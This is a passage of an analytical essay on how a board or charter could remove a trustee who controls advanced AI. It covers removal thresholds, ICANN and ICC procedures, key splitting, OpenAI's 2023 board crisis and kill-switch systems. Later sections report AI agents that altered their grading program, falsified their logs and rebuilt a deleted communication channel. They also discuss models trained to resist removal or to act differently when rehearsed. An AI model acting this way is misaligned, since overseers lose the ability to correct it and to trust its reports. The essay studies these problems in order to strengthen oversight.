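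People's answers also depend on which AI risk they fear most. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks that problem among the world's most pressing, but puts a takeover by AI itself first. Someone who mainly fears that a reckless trustee will lose control of the AI has reason to make removal easy, while someone more worried about a human dictator has reason to put more limits on the remover.

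Drafters can do more to make a betrayal reversible than to make it less likely. Poland's judges returned to work because a court outside the government's control could order their return within months. An AI charter could likewise let an outside court reinstate a dismissed trustee, and forbid the caretaker to do anything that a successor could not undo. If nobody can remove a trustee, there is no comparable way to correct a mistake. This favours a limited power of removal over an unlimited one or none, unless AI develops so fast that whoever controls it for those few months can keep control.

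## Whether requiring several bodies to agree solves the problem

Joan can control Carl because she alone can dismiss him. Suppose Ruth's deed instead names five protectors and lets any three of them dismiss him. If Joan wants the fund to invest in her son's restaurant, her threat to dismiss Carl means little until two other protectors back her. Cryptographers call this a *k*-of-*n* rule, meaning that *k* of the *n* people who hold a power must agree before anyone can use it.

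A charter for an AI trustee might also give one vote each to different kinds of institutions, such as a citizens' assembly, an attorney general, a panel of guardians, an assembly of states and a court. Each has different weaknesses, so a bribe or threat that works on one may fail on the others. But requiring more votes also makes it harder to dismiss a trustee who has broken the trust.

### How the threshold changes the two errors

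As an invented example, suppose each of five bodies has a 10% chance of being controlled by someone who wants an honest trustee gone. A body that hasn't been captured never votes to remove an honest trustee. If the trustee deserves removal, each body has a 70% chance of voting for it. Suppose also that what happens at one body is independent of what happens at the others.

If each of *n* bodies votes for removal with probability *p*, the binomial formula gives the chance that at least *k* of them do:

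P(at least *k*) = Σ<sub>*j* = *k* to *n*</sub> C(*n*, *j*) × *p*<sup>*j*</sup> × (1 − *p*)<sup>*n* − *j*</sup>

C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to pick *j* bodies out of *n*. There are ten ways to pick three bodies out of five, so the chance that exactly three are captured is 10 × 0.1<sup>3</sup> × 0.9<sup>2</sup>, or 0.81%. Adding the chances that exactly four or all five are captured gives about 0.86%.

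| Bodies that must agree, out of five | Honest trustee wrongly removed | Bad trustee removed | Bodies a bad trustee must win over to stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 99.8% | 5 |
| 2 | 8.1% | 96.9% | 4 |
| 3 | 0.9% | 83.7% | 3 |
| 4 | 0.05% | 52.8% | 2 |
| 5 | 0.001% | 16.8% | 1 |

The extremes look poor on these figures. Choosing between two and three bodies is harder, because requiring a third cuts wrongful removals by about 7 percentage points but adds about 13 points of failed removals. If the two errors are equally bad, requiring three is better unless the chance that the trustee has broken the trust is above about 36%. If a failed removal is ten times as bad as a wrongful one, as it might be with an AI that nobody could later bring under control, requiring two is better once that chance is above about 5%.

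### When one actor captures all five

The very low figures for wrongful removal depend on the bodies deciding independently. If there is also a 5% chance that a single actor, such as a powerful government, captures all five bodies, the chance of wrongful removal under the three-body rule rises from 0.9% to about 5.8%. Requiring all five to agree would lower it only to 5.0%, and would leave most bad trustees in office.

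Adding bodies doesn't help much either. If five of nine bodies had to agree, a bad trustee would lose office 90% of the time, compared with 84% with five bodies. But if the same government could still capture all nine, the chance of wrongful removal would be 5.1%. Keeping five bodies and halving the chance of such capture would reduce it to 3.3%.

Bodies can also fail together because they rely on the same information. If the trustee writes the only safety reports and has a 20% chance of deceiving everyone who reads them, the three-body rule removes a bad trustee 67% of the time. Even a rule that let any one body dismiss him would remove him at most 80% of the time.

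Separate sources of appointment, money and information matter more than the number of bodies. Requiring two decisions instead of one gave Poland's judges little protection, because the ruling party had influence over both. A founding endowment for each body would be safer than yearly contributions that a government could threaten to withhold, as José Bustani said the United States had done. Separate inspectors would make it harder for the trustee to lie convincingly, though each new team with access to a dangerous model could leak its secrets.

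### The judges of the International Criminal Court

Two groups must agree before a judge of the International Criminal Court can be removed. Under Article 46 of the court's founding treaty, the *Rome Statute*, two-thirds of the other judges must recommend removal, and then two-thirds of the member states must vote for it. That means 12 of the other 17 judges and 84 of the 125 member states, so six judges or 42 states can block a removal. A state that stays away has the same effect as one that votes no, because the treaty requires two-thirds of all members, not just of those voting.

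The prosecutor has less protection than a judge, because the judges have no say and 63 states are enough to remove him. The 82 votes that removed Khan would have been two short if he had been a judge, even if every judge had recommended his removal. To dismiss a deputy prosecutor, the states need a recommendation from the prosecutor, which gives one person a veto. It isn't obvious who could make that recommendation now that the prosecutor's post is empty.

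The judges and the states both decide whether to remove a judge, but they are only partly independent of each other because the states elect the judges. Judges serve a single nine-year term, so they don't need the states' votes again. An outsider can still put pressure on both groups. Laucci (2026), a defence lawyer at the court, lists its president, nine judges and both deputy prosecutors among the people under American or Russian sanctions. The United States is also urging states to leave the court, according to Just Security. Nobody has shown that this pressure changed a vote on removal. An outsider would have to sway 12 judges to start a removal and only six to block one.

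The states have never removed a judge this way, so there is little evidence of how well the procedure would work. The Empowered Community, which oversees part of the internet, has at least received some petitions.

### How ICANN's board can lose its job

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) is a California nonprofit that coordinates the system for turning names such as example.org into the numeric addresses computers use. Its *Bylaws for Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers* (2023) require it to act for the benefit of the public, so its board is in a position rather like an AI trustee's.

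For years the American government was the final check on ICANN, because ICANN did some of this work under a government contract. In March 2014 the government said it would give up that role but would not accept a replacement led by governments. The contract expired on 1 October 2016, after a federal court in Texas declined to intervene (Strickling, 2016, *Statement of Assistant Secretary Strickling on IANA Functions Contract*).

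People who took part in ICANN's work worried that nobody would then be able to make its board do anything. A working group set out a replacement in CCWG-Accountability's *Supplemental Final Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations* (2016). It proposed a legal association called the Empowered Community, in which five existing bodies each have one vote:

- the Address Supporting Organization (ASO), for the regional registries that hand out numeric addresses
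- the Country Code Names Supporting Organization, for the managers of national endings such as .uk
- the Generic Names Supporting Organization, for endings such as .com
- the At-Large Advisory Committee (ALAC), for individual users
- the Governmental Advisory Committee, for governments

The working group first planned to make the community a legal member of ICANN. Members of a California nonprofit have some powers that nobody can take away, including the power to dissolve it, and commenters on the draft feared the consequences. CCWG-Accountability's *Annex 01* (2016) explains that the group instead made the community ICANN's "sole designator", which can appoint and remove directors but has no such right to dissolve the corporation.

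In its *Comment on the CCWG-Accountability Draft Proposal on Work Stream 1 Recommendations*, the Heritage Foundation preferred a membership model. It objected that without one, the community's only power under state law would be to dismiss directors, and its other powers, such as rejecting a budget, would depend on threats or on ICANN's own bylaws. The working group thought this arrangement was enough because the board cannot change the most important bylaws without the community's consent.

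To recall the whole board, apart from ICANN's president, the community goes through these steps:

1. Someone gives one of the five bodies a petition with reasons. That body has 21 days to accept or reject it.
2. If it accepts, it has seven days to get the support of at least two others.
3. ICANN holds a public forum within 21 days, including at least one meeting in person. It expects the full board to attend, and the petitioners cannot run the meeting.
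4. Each body then has 21 days to support the recall, object or abstain. Silence counts as abstaining.
5. If at least four support the recall and no more than one objects, the directors lose office as soon as ICANN's secretary receives the notice.

This takes about 70 days, or longer if the forum waits for ICANN's next scheduled meeting. If the directors refuse to leave, the community can take them straight to court.

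With the invented figures above, a four-of-five rule would remove a bad board only 53% of the time. Some members of the working group wanted to require all five bodies to agree, or to let a single objection block a recall. Removing one director is easier. If ICANN's nominating committee chose the director, three bodies must agree and no more than one can object, so a vote of three to two fails. If one of the bodies nominated the director, a three-quarters majority within that body is enough, although it must invite comments from everyone else. A director who survives either procedure cannot face another for the rest of the term. This prevents harassment but also protects a bad director whose critics brought their case too early.

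The working group also argued about whether governments, which had previously only advised ICANN, should have a vote. Gross (2016), in *Dissent of Member Robin Gross to CCWG-Accountability Report*, objected that a vote would turn this advisory role into a deciding one. As a compromise, governments cannot vote on most challenges to a board decision that followed their unanimous advice. These challenges need the support of three of the other four bodies, instead of the usual four of five. For a recall of the whole board, this exception applies only if an independent panel has found that the board broke its rules by following the advice.

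#### Two petitions that found no second supporter

The Empowered Community has never recalled ICANN's board. According to BTW Media's *The Empowered Community that is not a member*, the community's first practical test was a June 2025 petition about delays to a review of ICANN's accountability. ALAC, the committee for individual users, wanted the board to reconsider. It needed the support of one other body within 21 days and did not get it.

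In May 2026 the board approved a change to the bylaws that would let it keep postponing such reviews. ALAC's *Rejection Action Petition Notice* (2026) calculated that the next accountability review might not deliver its recommendations until September 2029, nine years after the last one. ALAC again needed support from one other body to get a public forum, and rejecting the change would have taken three votes, including its own. Empowered Community Administration's *Rejection Process Termination Notice* (2026) records that no other body had supported the petition by the 9 June deadline, so the change stood.

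ALAC complained that the other bodies had dismissed its 2025 petition without explanation. But BTW Media reports that the country-code body explained publicly that, while it shared the concern about delays, it thought the review system needed rethinking before another review began. The address body, ASO (2026), explained that it had asked its regional communities for their views and received none in support.

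Neither petition sought to dismiss anyone, and the other bodies may have been right to refuse. Still, the board's decision could stand without anyone capturing four institutions, because it was enough for them to disagree about the remedy or to hear nothing from their members. A 70% chance of acting therefore seems too high. If each body had only a 40% chance of voting against a bad trustee, a three-of-five rule would remove him 32% of the time and ICANN's four-of-five rule only 9% of the time.

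The design works better when the board needs the community's consent. Some bylaws can change only with at least three votes in favour. The community approved such changes in 2023 and in July 2026, when four bodies voted yes and the governments abstained.

### Splitting a cryptographic key

Cryptography can enforce a voting rule that people could otherwise ignore, by making it technically impossible for too few of them to act. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to divide a secret so that any *k* of *n* holders can recover it. Suppose the secret is the number 7 and any two of three people should be able to find it. Each person gets one point on the line *y* = 7 + 3*x*: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Any two of them can draw the line and see that it crosses the vertical axis at 7. One person alone can't find the secret, because lines through a single point can cross the axis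 at any number. A parabola would require three holders, because it takes three points to determine one. Real systems use the same method with very large numbers and a kind of arithmetic that reveals nothing about the secret to a group that is too small.

Requiring every party to agree can block a decision if one of them becomes unable to act. This happened in 2025 to the International Association for Cryptologic Research, whose members design threshold systems. The association split the key to its online election among three people and required all three to unlock the result, so that no two could collude to read or change votes. Schneier (2025), in *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*, reports that after one of the three lost his part, the association had to void the election and run it again, this time allowing any two of the three to unlock the votes.

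If each of three holders has a 5% chance of losing a key, a rule requiring all three keys fails 14% of the time, while a rule requiring any two fails 0.7% of the time. But the second rule lets two holders collude without the third. heise online's *WTF* described this as a slight weakening of security, which seems fair for an election to a learned society's board. It would matter more if the key gave access to an advanced AI model.

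Key sharing could help with an AI trustee. A charter might make the trustee's access codes expire every month unless three of the five bodies renewed them, or require a backup of the model that no single body could open. Nobody could then bypass the threshold by forging a letter or claiming an emergency.

But the mathematics can only show that enough keys were used, not whether the trustee has broken the trust or whether the holders acted freely. It also can't take back a secret that the holders have already put together, so a trustee who copied the model while he had access would still have the copy.

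Institutions are easier to replace than keys, because people can appoint a new attorney general but can't reconstruct a secret once too many shares are lost. A charter still needs to provide for a body that stops working. If one of the five bodies collapses and removal still requires three votes, the chance of removing a bad trustee falls from 84% to 65%. ICANN's working group said that thresholds might have to change if bodies joined or left.

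### When many keys protect the incumbent

One obvious objection to all these designs is that they favour whoever is already in office. If removal requires four of five bodies to agree, a trustee can stay by winning over two of them, and he may run the technology all five depend on. Lowering the threshold in every case would also make honest trustees easier to remove, so drafters need to choose which cases get a lower one.

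The charter could let fewer bodies suspend a trustee than remove him. Suppose any two of the five can suspend him for 60 days, but removal takes three. On the original figures, a bad trustee would be suspended 97% of the time, while an honest one would face an 8% chance of suspension and less than a 1% chance of removal. The International Criminal Court did something similar with Khan, whom a committee suspended before the full membership voted. However, about 13% of bad trustees would be suspended and then return, knowing who had voted against them. Two captured bodies could also suspend an honest trustee repeatedly unless the charter limited how often each could try.

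Deadlines stop a body from protecting the trustee by delaying for years, but they work only if the charter also says how to count silence. At ICANN, silence helps the board. Suppose instead that silence counted as a vote for removal, and that each body had a 15% chance of staying silent whether or not the trustee was honest. With a bad trustee, that 15% would be part of the 30% of cases in which a body fails to act. The three-body rule would then remove a bad trustee 97% of the time, up from 84%, but the chance of wrongful removal would rise from 0.9% to about 9%. Requiring two votes instead of three would give close to the same result. A safer rule would count silence in favour of a temporary suspension but never in favour of removal.

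A charter can also make the trustee's term lapse unless enough bodies renew it, which reverses the default, as it did for the small council of states. If every body votes, requiring four of five to renew a term is the same as letting any two end it, so the trade-off remains. But the trustee, rather than its opponents, then has to find allies. ALAC failed twice because it had to persuade a second body to act against ICANN's board. If the board's postponement of its own reviews had expired unless three bodies consented, the board would have had to persuade them instead.

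## Whether a removal can be carried out against a trustee who controls AI

Even if enough bodies vote to dismiss a trustee who controls AI, someone still has to enforce the decision. South Africa had an army and stayed in Namibia for more than 23 years after the UN ended its mandate to govern the territory. A removal can also fail when the person dismissed has no army. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, and he had his job back within five days.

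### Five days at OpenAI

OpenAI's bylaws let a majority of its directors remove any other director without notice. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Altman as chief executive and removed him and the company's president, Greg Brockman, from the board. They said Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Brockman quit in protest. The directors made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive, but she tried to rehire Altman, according to Fortune (2023). On Sunday they replaced her with Emmett Shear, who used to run the streaming site Twitch.

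Microsoft had invested $13 billion in OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, openly backed Altman (Fortune, 2024). Microsoft then announced that Altman would lead a new research team there, which gave OpenAI's staff somewhere to go. By the end of Monday, 747 of the 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to join him, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). They wanted the three directors who still opposed Altman's return to reinstate him and resign. The fourth director who had voted to remove Altman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, signed the letter, although he had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before the vote (Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). On Tuesday the directors gave in, and only one of the four who had voted against Altman kept a seat on the new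 board.

Microsoft had no vote on OpenAI's board, but Altman's conditions for returning included vetting a new board with the approval of Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, according to California Insider's account of Altman's questioning in court by Elon Musk's lawyer in 2026. The dismissal also put the staff's money at risk, because it threatened a planned sale of employees' shares to investors at a price that valued the company at $86 billion.

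It isn't clear that the board was right to dismiss Altman. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, chose the law firm WilmerHale to review what had happened (OpenAI (2023)). According to OpenAI's summary, the lawyers concluded that the old board had acted within its "broad discretion" but that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal". They found that the directors had lost trust in him and had not acted out of concern about product safety. They also found that the directors had moved quickly, without warning the people most affected or giving Altman a chance to answer, and had not expected to destabilize the company. The lawyers reported to people who owed their seats to Altman's return, so their verdict is not neutral, but their account of the board's haste fits the public record.

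If the lawyers were right, the staff undid a wrongful removal, but they could have undone a justified one in the same way. A board that published its evidence and had a successor ready would probably have kept more of the staff on its side, though Microsoft would still have been offering them jobs.

### What a remover can use against a trustee who stays

A remover whose order the trustee ignores has to find somebody who controls something the trustee needs.

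| Source of leverage | Who holds it | How fast it works | What it would break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and courts where the data centres stand | The host government | Hours or days once a judge agrees | Little, if a successor is ready |
| Electricity | Power companies, grid operators and regulators | Minutes, or longer where a site has its own generators | Every service that runs at the site |
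| New chips, parts and repairs | Manufacturers, and governments that license exports | Months or years | Growth first, existing services later |
| Model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI | Usually the company | Minutes, if someone else already holds a copy | Little, unless the copy leaks |
| Staff | The employees | Days | Possibly the whole organization |
| AI trained to accept a lawful change of control | Whoever trains it | At once, if the training worked | Routine services, if the AI stops during a dispute |

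The first of these is by far the best. Police can escort a director out of a building without damaging anything, and they would seldom need to, because a company also relies on the host state to enforce its contracts and to determine whom its bank recognizes as its officers. However, this method works only if the host government wants the trustee removed.

Cutting off a data centre's electricity works even when the police won't act against a trustee, but a power company can't stop a dangerous training run without also stopping the hospital bookings that run in the same building. The successor would also inherit a data centre without power, so this method is useful for an emergency stop but not for replacing a trustee.

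Refusing to supply new or replacement chips would be slow to stop a trustee who already has many, because he can keep using them for years. Few companies would need to take part in the refusal, since TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the advanced chips, on machines from the Dutch company ASML. But chips fail slowly. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips in 2024, faulty chips or faulty chip memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. If every one of those faults had permanently destroyed a chip, Meta would have lost about 9% of its chips in a year at that rate.

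The Chip Security Act, a bill that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, would do little to change this. It would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location before they are exported. As introduced, it dealt with chips that leave the United States, so it would not help against a trustee whose data centres are in Texas. Knowing where a chip is also doesn't give anyone the ability to switch it off. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would go much further. It would give inspectors continuing physical access to the chips and prohibit anyone from keeping more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) together outside a monitored site.

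Custody of the weights matters more for putting a successor in charge. If the trustee has the only copy, the successor must get it from him or start again. If an independent custodian has a second copy, and several bodies share the keys to it, the successor can take over without the trustee's help. But nobody can recall weights that the trustee has already released to the public.

Staff were decisive at OpenAI, but people trying to remove a trustee can't count on them, because they may side with the trustee. If Davidson and colleagues are right that AI could replace the people who now run these organizations, a trustee in a few years might be able to carry on even if 97% of his employees walked out.

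### The switch and the right to use it

OpenAI now has a fast way to stop its own models. In November 2026 it described a central system for its research computers in OpenAI's *Control Room*. It works roughly like this, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026):

1. Monitoring models check what the models in training are thinking and doing.
2. If they find a serious problem, they send the job's identification number to Control Room.
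3. The next time that job asks for more output from its model, the system checks whether it still has permission and refuses.
4. The job can't continue beyond 35 seconds after the order to stop.

If Control Room breaks down or someone tampers with it, the models it covers stop by default. It covers all of OpenAI's frontier research, but services for customers have separate shutdown arrangements. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused the training and testing of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October 2026, after a research model got limited access to the internet.

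So the ability to stop is real. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) distinguish it from "institutional control", which means that identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide to use it. They wrote in October 2026 that, as far as they could see, no laboratory had said who outside the company could stop anything. The next month, OpenAI named four outside groups that would work inside the company to evaluate its models, safeguards and monitoring (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). This lets outsiders see much more, which anyone trying to remove a trustee would need, but evaluating a model does not give them the ability to halt it.

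Rosenbacke and colleagues propose a supervisor inside each laboratory whom the laboratory doesn't pay and can't dismiss. The supervisor could halt any action on a short published list, such as starting a training run above a certain size. The arrangement could begin as a contract, but they think it would eventually need a law, because a laboratory facing a costly stop might withdraw, restructure itself or move the work to a country the contract doesn't cover. American lawmakers were stepping up their efforts on an "AI Kill Switch" bill by August 2026, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Office of Rep. Lieu, 2026).

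Having the authority to remove a trustee may not be enough to carry out the removal. Switzerland's bank supervisor had broad powers over Credit Suisse and had worried about the bank for years, but it never used the strongest of those powers, and the bank collapsed over a weekend in 2023. A supervisor who has never stopped anything may hesitate when a stop would hurt millions of customers. This is why Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to test its stop procedure under independent observation, or admit that it has not.

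For a removal, I think the right to restart the AI models matters more than the right to stop them. Halting every model takes power from the trustee while the halt lasts, but if only he can lift it, he is effectively still the trustee. He could also use a halt against his successor. A charter could let the removing body order a halt and give only the caretaker or successor the right to end it. For this to work, someone outside the trustee's chain of command would have to run the system that stops and restarts the models.

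### AI that accepts a change of control

An AI could make it easier or harder to remove the trustee who controls it. In September 2026 Microsoft published draft rules that forbid its models from ever resisting correction or shutdown, and Anthropic's rules for Claude similarly forbid resisting shutdown. A model that followed these rules would not protect a trustee by refusing to shut down.

These rules give less guidance on whom the model should obey next. During the five days at OpenAI, a model that obeyed the chief executive would have followed Altman, then Murati, then Shear, then Altman again. If it obeyed whoever had the passwords, a dismissed trustee could keep control by not handing them over. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, gives the company's official decision-making processes the final say in conflicts over safety, and tells Claude to withdraw its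 help if someone steals the model or otherwise bypasses those processes. That would weigh against helping a trustee who defied his own board. It is less clear what Claude should do if the board defied an outside court.

The model could be trained to recognize a removal order only if several bodies have signed it with their cryptographic keys. Until it received such an order, it would act under the same limits as a human caretaker, keeping routine services going and refusing anything drastic, such as changing its own safeguards or training a successor model. This seems better than asking the model to decide whether a dismissal was lawful, since the model would then have a share of the removal power that nobody had given it.

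The serious difficulty is that the trustee trains the AI. A trustee who expected to lose office could train it to ignore a removal order, and outsiders might not find out until they issued one. Inspectors could rehearse a change of control every few months, but a model might behave differently if it could tell a rehearsal from a real one.

Even an honest trustee can't guarantee that its AI will obey. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN scientific panel's report, recount that OpenAI's agents altered the program that graded them and falsified their activity logs during the attack on Hugging Face. After OpenAI wiped the message board the agents had been using to communicate, they built another within days of the tests restarting, without being told to. Relying on AI like this as the main way to enforce a dismissal would be unwise.

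### Sabotage by rival states

If the host government protects the trustee, other governments could threaten to wreck the data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) argues that such threats already restrain the major powers, and calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. The paper is by Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then headed the data company Scale AI.

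They argue that a country with the only superintelligent AI could dominate all the others, so its rivals would rather sabotage the project than let it succeed. The rivals could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb the data centres, which are large and hard to hide. Because each government knows the others would do this, none should try to race ahead alone. Scher and colleagues' plan also includes disrupting a dangerous project if pressure such as sanctions and visa bans fails.

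Critics doubt that deterrence would work as it does with nuclear weapons. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold argued in 2025 that governments may misjudge how close a rival is to superintelligence, because the number of chips a project has is a poor guide to its progress, so they might attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The forecaster Peter Wildeford objected that sabotage might only delay a project, whereas a country that launches a nuclear attack can be fairly sure of devastating retaliation. Supporters can reply that a threat doesn't have to be certain to make a government cautious, and that a delay could help a lot if negotiators used it.

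Whatever its merits between states, sabotage is a bad way to remove a trustee. It ends the trustee's work without giving anyone else the job, so it is closer to termination than to removal. A government whose data centre has been sabotaged is also more likely to support the trustee than to arrest him. And the threat of sabotage works just as well against an honest trustee, so China or the United States could use it to demand favours from him, as Joan did from Carl, without having to hold any vote.

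### If the host state protects the trustee

Four things make it less likely that cutting off the trustee's resources would eventually work, even slowly and destructively.

The most obvious obstacle is that a trustee can run copies of his AI in several countries, and stopping him means shutting down all of them. If he runs it in five countries, and each has an independent 90% chance of obeying a shutdown order, the chance that all five obey is only 59%. A successor, though, needs just one working site to take over the service.

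Switching off a trustee's AI will also hurt a country whose banks and hospitals run on it, and the trustee can point this out. The damage is much smaller if the remover can replace the trustee and keep the AI running, which is another reason to have a successor, a second copy of the weights and willing staff ready beforehand.

Controlling chips also becomes a less effective way to remove a trustee as AI needs fewer of them. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that better algorithms had been the main source of recent growth in AI capabilities, and that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. If the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability fell by a factor of five each year (an invented rate), a model that needs 10,000 chips today would need 2,000 next year and only 16 after four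 years, few enough to fall outside the monitoring that Scher and colleagues propose. Kaplan still thinks computing power may be the most important resource for AI research, so a trustee with 16 chips would not be at the frontier. But he could still have a model as capable as the one the remover was worried about.

The last difficulty, which affects every candidate for the removal power, is that the host government can reach the police, courts, power companies and many of the staff, while nobody else can use most of them without its permission. If an assembly of states dismissed the head of a laboratory in California, it would in practice be asking the US government to enforce the decision. A state attorney general or a Delaware judge can act against the laboratory without asking the president, but would struggle if the federal government sided with the trustee on grounds of national security.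 The government may have strong reasons to do so. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

Whatever the charter said, the state with the data centres on its soil would then hold the real power of removal. That arrangement would have weak legitimacy, since Kenya, for example, has no more say over the US government than it has over Anthropic. A trustee who wanted to stay in office would also have only one government to win over.

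### Dividing the sites before any dispute

The founders of an international AI body could avoid this by splitting the chips among three countries, leaving a copy of the weights with a custodian in a fourth, and hiring the repair engineers from a fifth. Each host would promise by treaty to carry out the removing body's orders, and the host's own courts could enforce them.

A host can break such a promise. In 1988 the United States refused a visa to the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat, who wanted to address the UN General Assembly in New York, even though it had agreed to let people reach the UN's headquarters. The Assembly moved the debate to Geneva, where the UN already had a suitable building, and heard him there. A data centre is much harder to move than a debate, but a body with working sites in two other countries would have the same kind of alternative.

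If one of three hosts protected the trustee, he would keep a third of the chips and his successor would have the rest. At the hypothetical rate of progress above, in about eight months a third of the chips could do what all of them do today. The successor would also have improved by then, with twice as many chips, so the trustee would be behind but could still continue. Dividing the chips would give other governments time to pressure the host, which would gain much less by protecting him than if it had the whole project.

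Dividing the sites has drawbacks even if nobody breaks the treaty. Spies could steal the weights from more places, and work spread over three countries may be slower and more expensive. Two hosts could also cooperate to take over the project. A shared project that has not yet built anything could accept these drawbacks more easily than Anthropic or OpenAI, which would have to move chips and weights out of a country that already has them. The United States would also be more likely to agree while it still needs foreign chip factories, electricity or money, as it once needed foreign ground stations for Intelsat.
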